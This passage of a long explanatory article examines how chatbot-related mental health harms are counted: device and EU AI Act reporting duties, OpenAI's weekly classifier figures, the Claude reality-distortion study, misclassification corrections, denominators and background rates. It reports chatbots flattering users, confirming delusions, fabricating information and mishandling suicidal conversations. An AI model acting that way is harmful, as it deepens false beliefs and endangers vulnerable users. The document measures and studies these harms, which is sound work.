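Device reports cover AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device, such as software that detects bleeding on brain scans. If the software misses a bleed and the patient is seriously injured, both the hospital and the manufacturer may have to report it. But someone must first notice that the software contributed, and a radiologist who also missed the bleed may record only a late diagnosis. The duty to report does not address this failure to notice, which is also why clinical notes tend to miss cases involving chatbot advice.

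General chatbots are mostly outside the FDA's system for medical devices because their makers do not sell them for medical use. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder. A psychiatrist can still send the FDA a voluntary report about ChatGPT, but OpenAI has no duty as a device manufacturer to investigate. A search of MAUDE that finds no cases of chatbot psychosis would therefore provide almost no evidence about how often it happens.

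Hospital safety reports can include software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. If an AI scribe writes the wrong dose in a note and a nurse catches it, she can report a near miss. Whether she does depends on her workload and on whether she realises that software wrote the note, and a standard form may have no box for AI. Hospitals generally keep these reports confidential, partly so that staff will admit mistakes. The reports concern care that the hospital provided, so they would not normally include a patient who arrives with delusions after months of talking to a chatbot at home. They might include a patient whose condition worsens because of a chatbot he uses on the ward.

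### The patient with worsening delusions

Of these duties, only Article 55 of the EU AI Act could plausibly require a report about a patient whose delusions worsened after using a general chatbot. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that prioritises emergency patients, and a general chatbot does not normally count as one. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) describes a later regulation that postponed the main rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Reporting under Article 73 will probably be delayed too, since it depends on which systems count as high-risk. For AI that is itself a medical device, reports of harm to health go through Europe's existing device rules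 instead.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the company behind the model to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These incidents include serious harm to health, and the code of practice that accompanies the law includes mental health. A psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital could qualify, but a few weeks of stronger suspicions at home might not. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason not to report.

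Companies and regulators have begun to act under these rules. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a report that the law may not have required. In November 2026, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the public cannot count the reports because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, Article 55 and Article 73 reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

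The company also has to know about the patient and see a reasonable likelihood that its model contributed. This duty did not apply to any of the 38 Danish patients when their notes were written, because the search ended in June 2025 and the duty began that August. If a similar patient entered the same hospital today, the AI Act would not require her psychiatrist to tell OpenAI, and confidentiality rules would normally require her consent. The company would have to hear from her, a relative or a lawyer, or find the conversations in its own logs.

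## Company estimates from chat logs

A company that runs a chatbot can look for signs of illness in conversations that no doctor, lawyer or journalist hears about. There are too many to read by hand, so the company writes a description of what to look for and has a classifier, often a language model, apply it to the conversations. The company then divides the number of flagged users, conversations or messages by the total.

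Company estimates from chat logs have a denominator and do not depend on anyone filing a report. But the classifier uses only the text of the chats, without a clinical examination of the user or a record of later hospital admissions.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

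| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The technology newsletter Platformer converted the first figure to 560,000 people a week, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rows overlap because one user can show several kinds of signs.

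OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the numbers significantly. It expected to revise its definitions and methods, and said later figures might not be comparable. It also said it had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it did not publish the classifier's sensitivity or specificity with the figures. It reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging ChatGPT's replies, not whether users were ill.

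### Why small errors matter

Suppose that 0.02% of a chatbot's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that the company detects them with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%. Among a million users, 200 would be true cases, and the classifier would flag 160 of them. It would also flag about 500 of the other 999,800 users. The company would report about 660 flagged users, or 0.066%, which is more than three times the true share. Only 24% of the flagged users would be true cases.

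The Rogan–Gladen correction works back from the flagged share to the true one. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it by writing the flagged share as true positives plus false positives:

> flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

> true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

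In the example, this is (0.00066 + 0.9995 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1), or 0.00016 ÷ 0.7995, which recovers the 0.02%.

The correction works only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. Here is what happens to the same 0.066% if the sensitivity stays at 80% and the assumed specificity changes slightly:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share of users |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.070% |
| 99.97% | 0.045% |
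| 99.95% | 0.020% |
| 99.94% | 0.008% |
| 99.93% | Below zero |

OpenAI's figure for the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is 0.07%. A classifier with a specificity of 99.93% would flag that share even if no users had any such signs. The true share is certainly not zero, but most of the flagged users could be false positives. The figure could also be too low. If the classifier raised no false alarms but found only 40% of the cases, the true share would be 0.175%.

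To measure a specificity of 99.95% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 190,000 users without signs. It is much easier to have clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations and estimate the positive predictive value. Multiplying the flagged share by that value and dividing by the sensitivity gives the same answer (0.066% × 24% ÷ 0.8 = 0.02%). But sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the 40 missed cases in the example are among almost a million unflagged users.

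*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that flags suicidal thoughts and self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the classifier's results and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The classifier had flagged all six, plus five others, so its specificity was 99.2% but its positive predictive value was only 55%. With six true cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 54% to 100%. At the same sensitivity and specificity, if 0.02% of conversations had contained such content instead of about 1%, only about 2% of the flagged conversations would have been true cases.

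A classifier's error rates can also change with the text it classifies. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's public moderation model with a filter made by Verily, the health company that employs most of the paper's authors. On 1,800 simulated messages, the OpenAI model detected 41.9% of the mental health crises, with a specificity of 99.9%. On 794 messages from another dataset, it detected 88.2%, with a specificity of 89.9%. OpenAI did not say whether this model produced its weekly figures, so these error rates cannot be used to correct them.

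The share of conversations counted as being about mental health can depend heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. Only 0.21% qualified when the definition required a real person asking for help with a psychological problem, but 4.90%, 23 times as many, qualified when it included any mental health content, even peripheral.

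Their classifier had a specificity of 95%, so it would flag about 5% of conversations even if none were about mental health. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 4.90% therefore gives a result slightly below zero, which is impossible because some of the conversations clearly were about mental health. The likely explanation is that the error rates, estimated from only 370 conversations, did not carry over exactly to the full set. McBain and colleagues recommend that companies and researchers report crises, clinical conversations and broader emotional conversations separately.

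### The Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined both the chatbot's behaviour and the user's state. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest on several scales, each with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe.

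One scale was "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs:

- Mild: Claude flatters the user or lets a minor error pass, such as a mistaken statistic.
- Moderate: Claude validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information.
- Severe: Claude confirms delusional beliefs, such as a government plot against the user, or provides fabricated information.

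The severe level applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Tangermann wrote in the Futurism article *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* that 1 in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but later acknowledged in the same article that the study measured the potential for distortion. A severe rating does not show that the user came to believe anything false. A conversation can also be rated severe for fabricated information, without any delusion, though Sharma and colleagues found outright fabrication to be rare.

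The researchers also looked for "actualized" distortion, meaning signs in the conversation that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. They found this in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. This is the closest the study comes to counting harms. The researchers consider it a probable lower bound, because people can act on a belief and never tell Claude. But false positives could offset the missed cases. Even with a specificity of 99.95%, the method would wrongly flag about 0.05% of conversations, roughly as many as the researchers found.

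In the published checks, the screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the later ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. By that standard, rating a moderate conversation as severe counts as agreement, so it is unclear how many of the severe ratings were correct. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

The Claude study's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while the Claude study counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved in a risky way. One user caught up in a delusion might start ten such conversations in a week.

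A rate per conversation also depends on what else people use the chatbot for. Software development made up about 40% of Claude conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions studied. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If Claude attracted many more programmers, the overall rate would fall even if the risk to existing users stayed the same.

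Trends are even harder to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers used conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the conversations had become riskier or whether different users had begun leaving ratings.

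### A sign of distress is not a harm

OpenAI's figures include the background rate of illness among users, so they count people whose symptoms are unrelated to ChatGPT. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies that no outside force can do that and suggests talking to a professional. This user would presumably count towards the 0.07% even if the reply helped. A classifier may also flag a novelist who writes in the voice of a deluded character.

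Other harms, such as bromide poisoning or a late cancer diagnosis after a chatbot's advice, may leave no sign in the conversation. A classifier for psychosis would probably miss both, so the number of people harmed could be higher or lower than OpenAI's figures.

### Why weekly figures do not add up to a year

Multiplying 0.07% by 52 weeks gives 3.6%, but that would be the yearly share only if the classifier flagged entirely different people every week. If it flagged the same people all year, the yearly share would still be 0.07%. With 800 million users, those two extremes are 29 million people and 560,000. For a stable group of users:

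> yearly share = weekly share × 52 ÷ average number of weeks in which a flagged person is flagged

If the average flagged person appears in 13 weeks of the year, the yearly share is 0.28%. OpenAI has not published how often the same users reappear, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual yearly share.

False positives also build up over a year. In the earlier example, a user without signs has a 0.05% chance of being flagged in any one week. If the errors are independent from week to week, that user has a 2.6% chance of at least one false flag in a year, which amounts to about 25,700 people among a million such users. If the same 200 people were ill all year, they would make up less than 1% of everyone flagged. Real errors are less independent, because the classifier would probably flag the same novelist repeatedly, but a yearly list would still contain a larger share of false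 positives than a weekly one.

### What outsiders can check

Only the companies can produce figures like these for all their users, because they have the conversations and know how many users there are. The conversations are also too private to publish. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) argues that researchers, policymakers and the public should have access to more usage data, because a handful of companies hold most of it. Even a rough estimate is useful, because OpenAI's figures show that its users include far more people with possible signs of serious illness than the few dozen patients in the hospital studies would suggest.

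But outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' figures. OpenAI could lower its next estimate by making its definition stricter, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a real improvement without seeing the old and new definitions and their error rates. Anka Reuel, a researcher quoted in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, says people are making highly consequential decisions about AI based on very limited data. Her colleague Shayne Longpre adds that "no single company report tells the whole story".

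Public chat datasets are too small to measure rare harms. Reuel, Longpre and their colleagues combined seven datasets into the AI Observatory, which contains 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users. If 0.07% of those users showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be only three or four people.

Other researchers use chat logs that affected people donate. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* describes research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, some of whom came through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects such logs. Donated logs can show in detail how a delusion develops, but not what share of users develop one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) acknowledges that its participants had to be willing and able to report harm, and that it had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes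 for them.

Companies began to give researchers limited access to their data in 2026. Anthropic let three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each design a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. None of the studies measured psychiatric harm. Anthropic concedes that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that the analysis tool tends to flag too many conversations as concerning, and that its open-ended categories cannot support strong claims about how common a harm is.

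In August 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce published an evaluation that drew on data from OpenAI and Anthropic about real mental health conversations. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the companies sent anonymised patterns, not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic, and released a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. A user with signs of psychosis may therefore face less risk from ChatGPT now than in October 2025, but a count of such users would not show the change. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have updated its weekly figures.

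Independent clinicians could check those figures without taking any conversations out of the company. Reading the conversations of 400 randomly chosen flagged users would let them estimate a positive predictive value of 24% to within about four percentage points. They would still need medical records to find out what happened to those users afterwards.

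## Denominators and background rates

The same cases can produce very different rates, depending on what a researcher divides them by. Here are the 38 Danish patients over five denominators:

| Denominator | Number of people | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the region | 1,400,000 | 2.7 |
| Psychiatric patients | 53,974 | 70 |
| Patients who used chatbots, if 30% did | 16,192 | 235 |
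| Heavy users, if 3% of patients were | 1,619 | 2,347 |
| Patients with a chatbot mentioned in their notes | 126 | 30,159 |

The 30% and 3% are guesses, and the fourth row also assumes that all 38 were heavy users. The rate among residents would help a health service plan its budget. Someone with bipolar disorder who is deciding whether to use a chatbot needs the rate among patients who use one. The last row is nearly useless because the notes omit most harmless use.

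None of these rates accounts for time. A patient who came to the emergency department once counts as much as one who spent the whole 33 months in treatment, although the second had far more chances to become a case. Epidemiologists usually correct for this by counting person-years. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year, as do two people followed for six months each, taken together.

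### Hours and conversations

Measuring use instead of users can reverse a comparison. Suppose two chatbots each harm 100 people in a year:

| | General assistant | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours per user per year | 12 | 240 |
| Cases per 100,000 users | 10 | 100 |
| Cases per million hours | 8.3 | 4.2 |

The companion is ten times as dangerous per user and half as dangerous per hour. Both calculations are correct, so the choice depends on how the harm arises. Road safety researchers often divide crashes by miles driven because every mile brings a new chance of a crash. Hours of chatting would be a comparable denominator only if 240 people chatting for one hour each ran the same total risk as one person chatting for 240 hours. That seems unlikely for a delusion that takes weeks of immersion to develop.

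The illness can also increase hours of use. If people who are becoming manic stay up all night with a chatbot, their hours enlarge the denominator and make the chatbot look safer. Using conversations as the denominator has a different weakness, since the software partly determines where a conversation ends. A company that made its app start a new conversation after every 50 messages would lower its rate of harm per conversation without changing what anyone read or wrote.

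### Percentages that only look alike

Three of the published figures seem close enough to confirm one another:

| Figure | Among whom | Over what time | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, 0.013% | Patients, apparently all in mental health care | 40 months | Notes of chatbot use that worsened psychosis |
| Central Denmark, 0.07% | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | Notes of chatbot use that may have contributed to any mental illness |
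| OpenAI, 0.07% | ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |

OpenAI's figure is more than five times that of Bergson and colleagues, who saw the two as converging, and the gap widens when both cover the same length of time. The Vanderbilt notes span 176 weeks. If each of the 28 episodes lasted 13 weeks, about two of the 215,712 patients were ill in an average week, or 0.001%. OpenAI's figure is about 70 times as high. If every episode had lasted a full year, OpenAI's figure would still be 18 times as high.

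Psychotic symptoms should be more common among psychiatric patients than among ChatGPT's users in general, so if the two figures measured the same thing, the one for patients should be higher. It is lower, probably because OpenAI searched everyone's messages, while the Vanderbilt team relied on what clinicians wrote down.

The Danish figure matches OpenAI's to two decimal places by coincidence. Another year of notes would have added to the 38 cases, but OpenAI's figure is a weekly share, so a longer observation period would not by itself increase it.

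A fourth figure is almost the same as Vanderbilt's. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports a survey of 4,156 readers who did not know the topic in advance. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they described 77 cases. Assuming that each reader had 150 family members, co-workers and close friends, or 623,400 in total, he estimated a rate of about 1 in 8,000, or 0.012%.

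Alexander tested the method by asking how many of these contacts were named Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers came close to the known rates. That supports the figure of 150 contacts, but people are more likely to know a friend's name than to know that the friend has delusions. His denominator also includes people who never used a chatbot. He treated the result as roughly a yearly incidence and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. From six cases, he estimated a rate of 1 in 100,000 for people who had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic.

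### Observed and expected cases

Coincidental cases are a familiar problem in vaccine research, because when a campaign reaches millions of people, some will fall ill soon afterwards for unrelated reasons. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* estimates background rates during the 2009 swine flu campaign, so that doctors could tell coincidences from side effects.

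They can then compare the number of cases observed with the number expected:

> expected cases = people exposed × length of the risk window × background rate

The risk window is the time during which the exposure could plausibly cause the illness, such as the 42 days after an injection. If the ratio of observed to expected cases is above 1, it suggests an excess.

*COVID-19 Pathogenesis*, a review article, describes an example from Denmark and Norway. Researchers expected 30 blood clots in the veins among 281,264 people who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and observed 59. That is about twice as many as expected, an excess of roughly 11 per 100,000 vaccinated people.

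The case definition can determine whether an excess is visible. *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2*, a British study, found that after a first dose of the same vaccine, clots in the veins were only 1.12 times as common as expected, while a rare type of clot in the brain was 4.14 times as common. The broad category contained so many ordinary clots that they nearly hid the excess of rare ones.

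An equally narrow definition for chatbots, such as delusions about ChatGPT, would not work because nobody had delusions about ChatGPT before it existed. The expected number of cases would be zero, so every case would look like an excess, including people who would otherwise have had delusions about television.

### First episodes among 800 million users

To estimate how many users would become psychotic anyway, one needs a background rate. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of first episodes in people aged 18 to 64. They found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. Applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025:

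> 800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 first episodes a year

Even if chatbots caused no psychosis, between 176,000 and 254,000 ChatGPT users would be expected to develop it in a year. This estimate assumes that the same 800 million people use ChatGPT all year and that they fall ill at the pooled rate. The range reflects only the confidence interval for that rate.

The real uncertainty is larger because the studies differed far more than chance would explain, and 79% of them came from Europe. Part of the variation came from how researchers found cases. Population registers, which cover a whole health system, gave rates of non-affective psychosis (psychosis without a mood disorder, such as schizophrenia) 9.64 times as high (confidence interval 2.72 to 31.82) as studies that counted people arriving at a service for the first time. The background rate is therefore subject to ascertainment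 bias too, and *Background incidence rates from electronic healthcare databases for vaccine safety monitoring* warns that errors in it can substantially distort the observed-to-expected ratio.

The 213,000 figure counts new cases, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which includes people who have been ill for years. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether AI psychosis should be a separate diagnosis, points out that OpenAI's estimate does not distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI.

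A better comparison is with prevalence. *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (Masley, 2025) cites figures of 24 million people with schizophrenia and 40 million with bipolar disorder, together 0.8% of the world's population. If ChatGPT's users were typical, 6.4 million of them would have one of these illnesses. If about one in eleven of those users showed signs in a given week, they alone would account for OpenAI's figure of 560,000, even if chatbots had caused or worsened none of the cases.

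### How far coincidence goes

Masley uses similar arithmetic to argue that stories of delusional users should not surprise anyone. He estimates, with what he calls very rough guesses, that 1 in 444 people are prone to religious delusions. That rate would give 2.25 million such people among a billion weekly chatbot users, compared with perhaps 10,000 who believe a chatbot is God. He also suggests that online groups of these believers grew in April and May 2025 because ChatGPT's user numbers roughly doubled around that time.

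This is a good reason not to infer harm from the number of stories, but a poor reason to infer safety, because the 2.25 million are also the people whom a flattering chatbot would be most likely to hurt. The size of this vulnerable population is not enough to determine whether those 10,000 would have been equally ill without the chatbot, which is the question in dispute.

Large background numbers can also conceal a lot of harm. If chatbots raised users' risk of a first episode by 10%, they would cause about 21,000 extra cases a year, and the total would still be within the range of 176,000 to 254,000. If they instead tripled the risk for 1% of users and left everyone else unaffected, the risk ratio across all users would be only 1.02, but there would be about 4,300 extra cases a year.

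Manufacturers' early analyses of COVID-19 vaccines showed no excess of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, according to *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025). After Israel's health ministry noticed cases in young men, researchers split the numbers by age and sex and found an excess in younger people, especially males after the second dose. Serradell and colleagues all worked for vaccine manufacturers, which had to produce these analyses every month and had reason to want fewer of them, but they still found the method useful for examining a suspicion raised elsewhere.

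For chatbots, an obvious group to split off is people in a spell of very heavy use. Suppose 1% of the 800 million users have one such spell a year, lasting four weeks:

> 8,000,000 × (4 ÷ 52) × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 164 first episodes

Each year, only about 164 people would by chance have a first episode begin during a spell of heavy chatbot use. If investigators found 1,000, chance would be a very poor explanation. But there could be an excess even if the chatbot did no harm, because the illness could have come first and driven the heavy use. Only the order of events in each case could distinguish this from harm caused by the chatbot.

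### Eleven cases in Central Denmark

The same calculation for the Danish region makes the 11 recorded cases of delusions look very few. It depends on several assumptions:

- The region's 1.4 million residents become psychotic at the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 a year.
- The study period lasted 2.8 years, and the population did not change.
- On average, 30% of residents used chatbots during that time. This is a guess, and the true share was close to zero for the first three months.
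- People who were about to become psychotic were as likely as anyone else to use chatbots.
- Chatbots caused no psychosis.

The region would then expect about 1,000 first episodes, around 300 of them in people who used chatbots. The number among users would fall to 100 if 10% of people used chatbots and rise to 500 if 50% did. The estimate also depends on age, because the pooled rate covers only people aged 18 to 64. If they made up 60% of residents and nobody else became ill, the region would expect about 620 first episodes, including 190 among users.

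Dividing 11 by 300 does not measure the effect of chatbots on psychosis, because the two figures cover different groups of people. The 300 are all the chatbot users with a first episode, whether or not a chatbot had anything to do with it. The 11 are patients whose notes linked a chatbot to their delusions, and some of them had probably been ill for years. Reading the result, 0.04, as a relative risk would imply that chatbots prevent 96% of psychosis, which is implausible.

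The comparison shows that coincidence could easily produce 11 such notes. That would happen if one in 27 of the 300 users had talked to a chatbot about a delusion and a clinician had recorded it in a way that suggested harm. The count is therefore no evidence that psychosis is more common among users than it would otherwise have been.

The count is not evidence of safety either. Vaccine manufacturers allow for missing reports by recalculating the ratio as if people had reported only 50% or 25% of cases. At 25%, the 11 Danish cases would become 44. At 5.4%, the figure in the invented example at the start, they would become about 200. Nobody knows the actual percentage. Østergaard told Aarhus University that his study had found only the tip of the iceberg. He may be right, but the records cannot show how many cases are missing.

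The total number of first episodes in the region would reveal only a large effect. If chatbots raised users' risk by 20%, they would add about 60 cases to the expected 1,000, and the new total would still fall within the range implied by the pooled rate's confidence interval, 860 to 1,230. If chatbots doubled users' risk, they would add about 300 cases, which a good register might well detect.

### When the background rate does not fit

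Most reported chatbot harms are existing illnesses that got worse, so the right background rate is how often patients relapse or deteriorate without a chatbot, not how often first episodes occur. If 1,000 patients with schizophrenia used chatbots and 30% of such patients normally relapsed each year, 300 relapses would be expected in a year in that small group alone, even if chatbots had no effect. Serradell and colleagues had a similar problem when regulators asked whether vaccines had worsened autoimmune disease, because background rates for people who already had the disease were largely unavailable.

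Another mismatch arises when researchers look harder for illness in one group than in the other. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, tested how much such differences matter. They used four large American health databases and 93 conditions that vaccines could not plausibly cause, so a sound method should rarely have found an excess of any of them. The simplest comparisons flagged between 30% and 100% of the conditions as possible side effects. Even after adjustment for age and sex, 12 of 13 analyses flagged at least 40%.

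One remedy was to take the background rate from the weeks after an ordinary doctor's visit, since people who have just been vaccinated have also just been in contact with the health system. Combined with the age and sex adjustment, this cut false alarms for one vaccine in one database from 70% to 30%. In some other comparisons, using the post-visit rate without that adjustment made the results worse.

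Researchers studying chatbots could easily repeat the mistake by interviewing users about strange beliefs and taking the background rate from hospital diagnoses. They would then find an excess among users of any product. To get a comparable background rate, they would have to conduct the same interviews with people who do not use chatbots.

### Separating more harm from more use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework for judging whether AI is becoming more harmful or only more widely used. An analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two successive periods and assigns the result to one of four categories:

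| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

One strength of the framework is that it has a formal result, "unclassifiable", for cases where the evidence is too weak. Its examples of AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were unclassifiable because the number of people the attackers had targeted could not be measured.

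The main example concerns conversations in the United States in which people seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harm if the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Incident databases were of little use. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database represented two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and almost all of the increase came from two entries that each covered large numbers of conversations.

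Mengesha and colleagues therefore combined ChatGPT's user numbers with its share of web traffic and its share of American users to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot each week. The estimate rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied it by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, to estimate the number of relevant conversations.

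For the share of bad responses, they used OpenAI's test results: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The yearly totals were:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

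Exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, so the category is "mitigating". The paper gives the last change as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the fraction should be 1.7/3, or about 0.57. The unrounded totals give 0.56. The error does not affect the classification.

Using a fixed 0.15% is a bigger problem. OpenAI published that figure once, in October 2025, and the estimate applies it to every month of both years and to every company's chatbot. Estimated exposure therefore tripled only because the number of users did. If people became more willing to discuss suicide with chatbots during those two years, the estimate would not reflect it.

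The 0.15% does not affect harm per conversation, because it multiplies both the harm and the exposure and cancels out. The trend in harm per conversation comes entirely from the assumed drop in bad responses from 60% to 8%. Those percentages come from tests on conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, and the company warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI separately estimated that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in actual use. This estimate supports the direction of the change, but it covers only one company's product and does not show how common bad responses were before the drop.

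Other chatbots may not have improved as much. If their share of bad responses had stayed at 60%, and overall use had grown at a steady pace, harm per conversation in 2025 would have been about 44% instead of 33%. The category would still be "mitigating", but the improvement would be much smaller. The figure for early 2024 is also doubtful because it comes from tests of GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not release until May 2024.

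Yearly totals don't show when the change happened. Under the paper's assumptions, bad responses became much rarer after July 2025. Even if use had grown by 30% between July and October, the monthly number of bad responses would have fallen by about 83%. Yet the paper describes harm as increasing, because it compares all of 2025 with all of 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

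The published weights are 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". They come from random draws that let each harm estimate be wrong by up to a factor of two and each exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5, and both limits were guesses. A direct calculation with the same factors, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat, gives roughly 82% for "mitigating", 4% for "unclassifiable" and 14% for "escalating". The published classifier presumably applies another rule that moves results into "unclassifiable".

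Both versions are weighted as if errors in harm and exposure were independent. But the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of users affects both equally. The 58.6% is best read as the result of a set of guesses, not as the probability that chatbots became safer.

This example also counts a chatbot's bad responses as harms, whether or not they led to an injury. Someone may ignore a bad answer, or attempt suicide despite a good one. Nobody has measured how many of the estimated 4 million conversations in 2025 led to an injury. If most of the danger comes from a few very long conversations, in which safeguards may work less well, the number of bad responses could halve while the number of injuries barely changes.

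## Detecting signals in voluntary reports

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they reach the market, has long used spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients can choose to send to the regulator when they suspect that a medicine has caused harm. Nobody sends reports about people who took the same medicine and stayed well, so the reports lack a denominator, the total number of people who took it. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that researchers therefore cannot calculate risks from the reports.

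Regulators use voluntary reports to look for signals. A signal is information that suggests a possible new link between a product and an event and is convincing enough to justify checking. The main statistical method is disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an event appears among reports about one product with how often it appears among reports about others. The calculation uses only the reports, so regulators don't need to know how many people used the product.

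### Comparing reports with reports

Psychiatric Times (2025) carried a review of chatbot harms whose writers knew of no systematic monitoring of them, so the example here is invented. Suppose a regulator has collected 1,000 reports about chatbots, 200 of them about a product called chatbot A:

| | Delusions | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 (a) | 170 (b) | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 20 (c) | 780 (d) | 800 |
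| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Delusions appear in 15% of the reports about chatbot A and 2.5% of the reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first share by the second:

> PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.15 ÷ 0.025 = 6.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, dividing the delusion reports by the other reports for each product:

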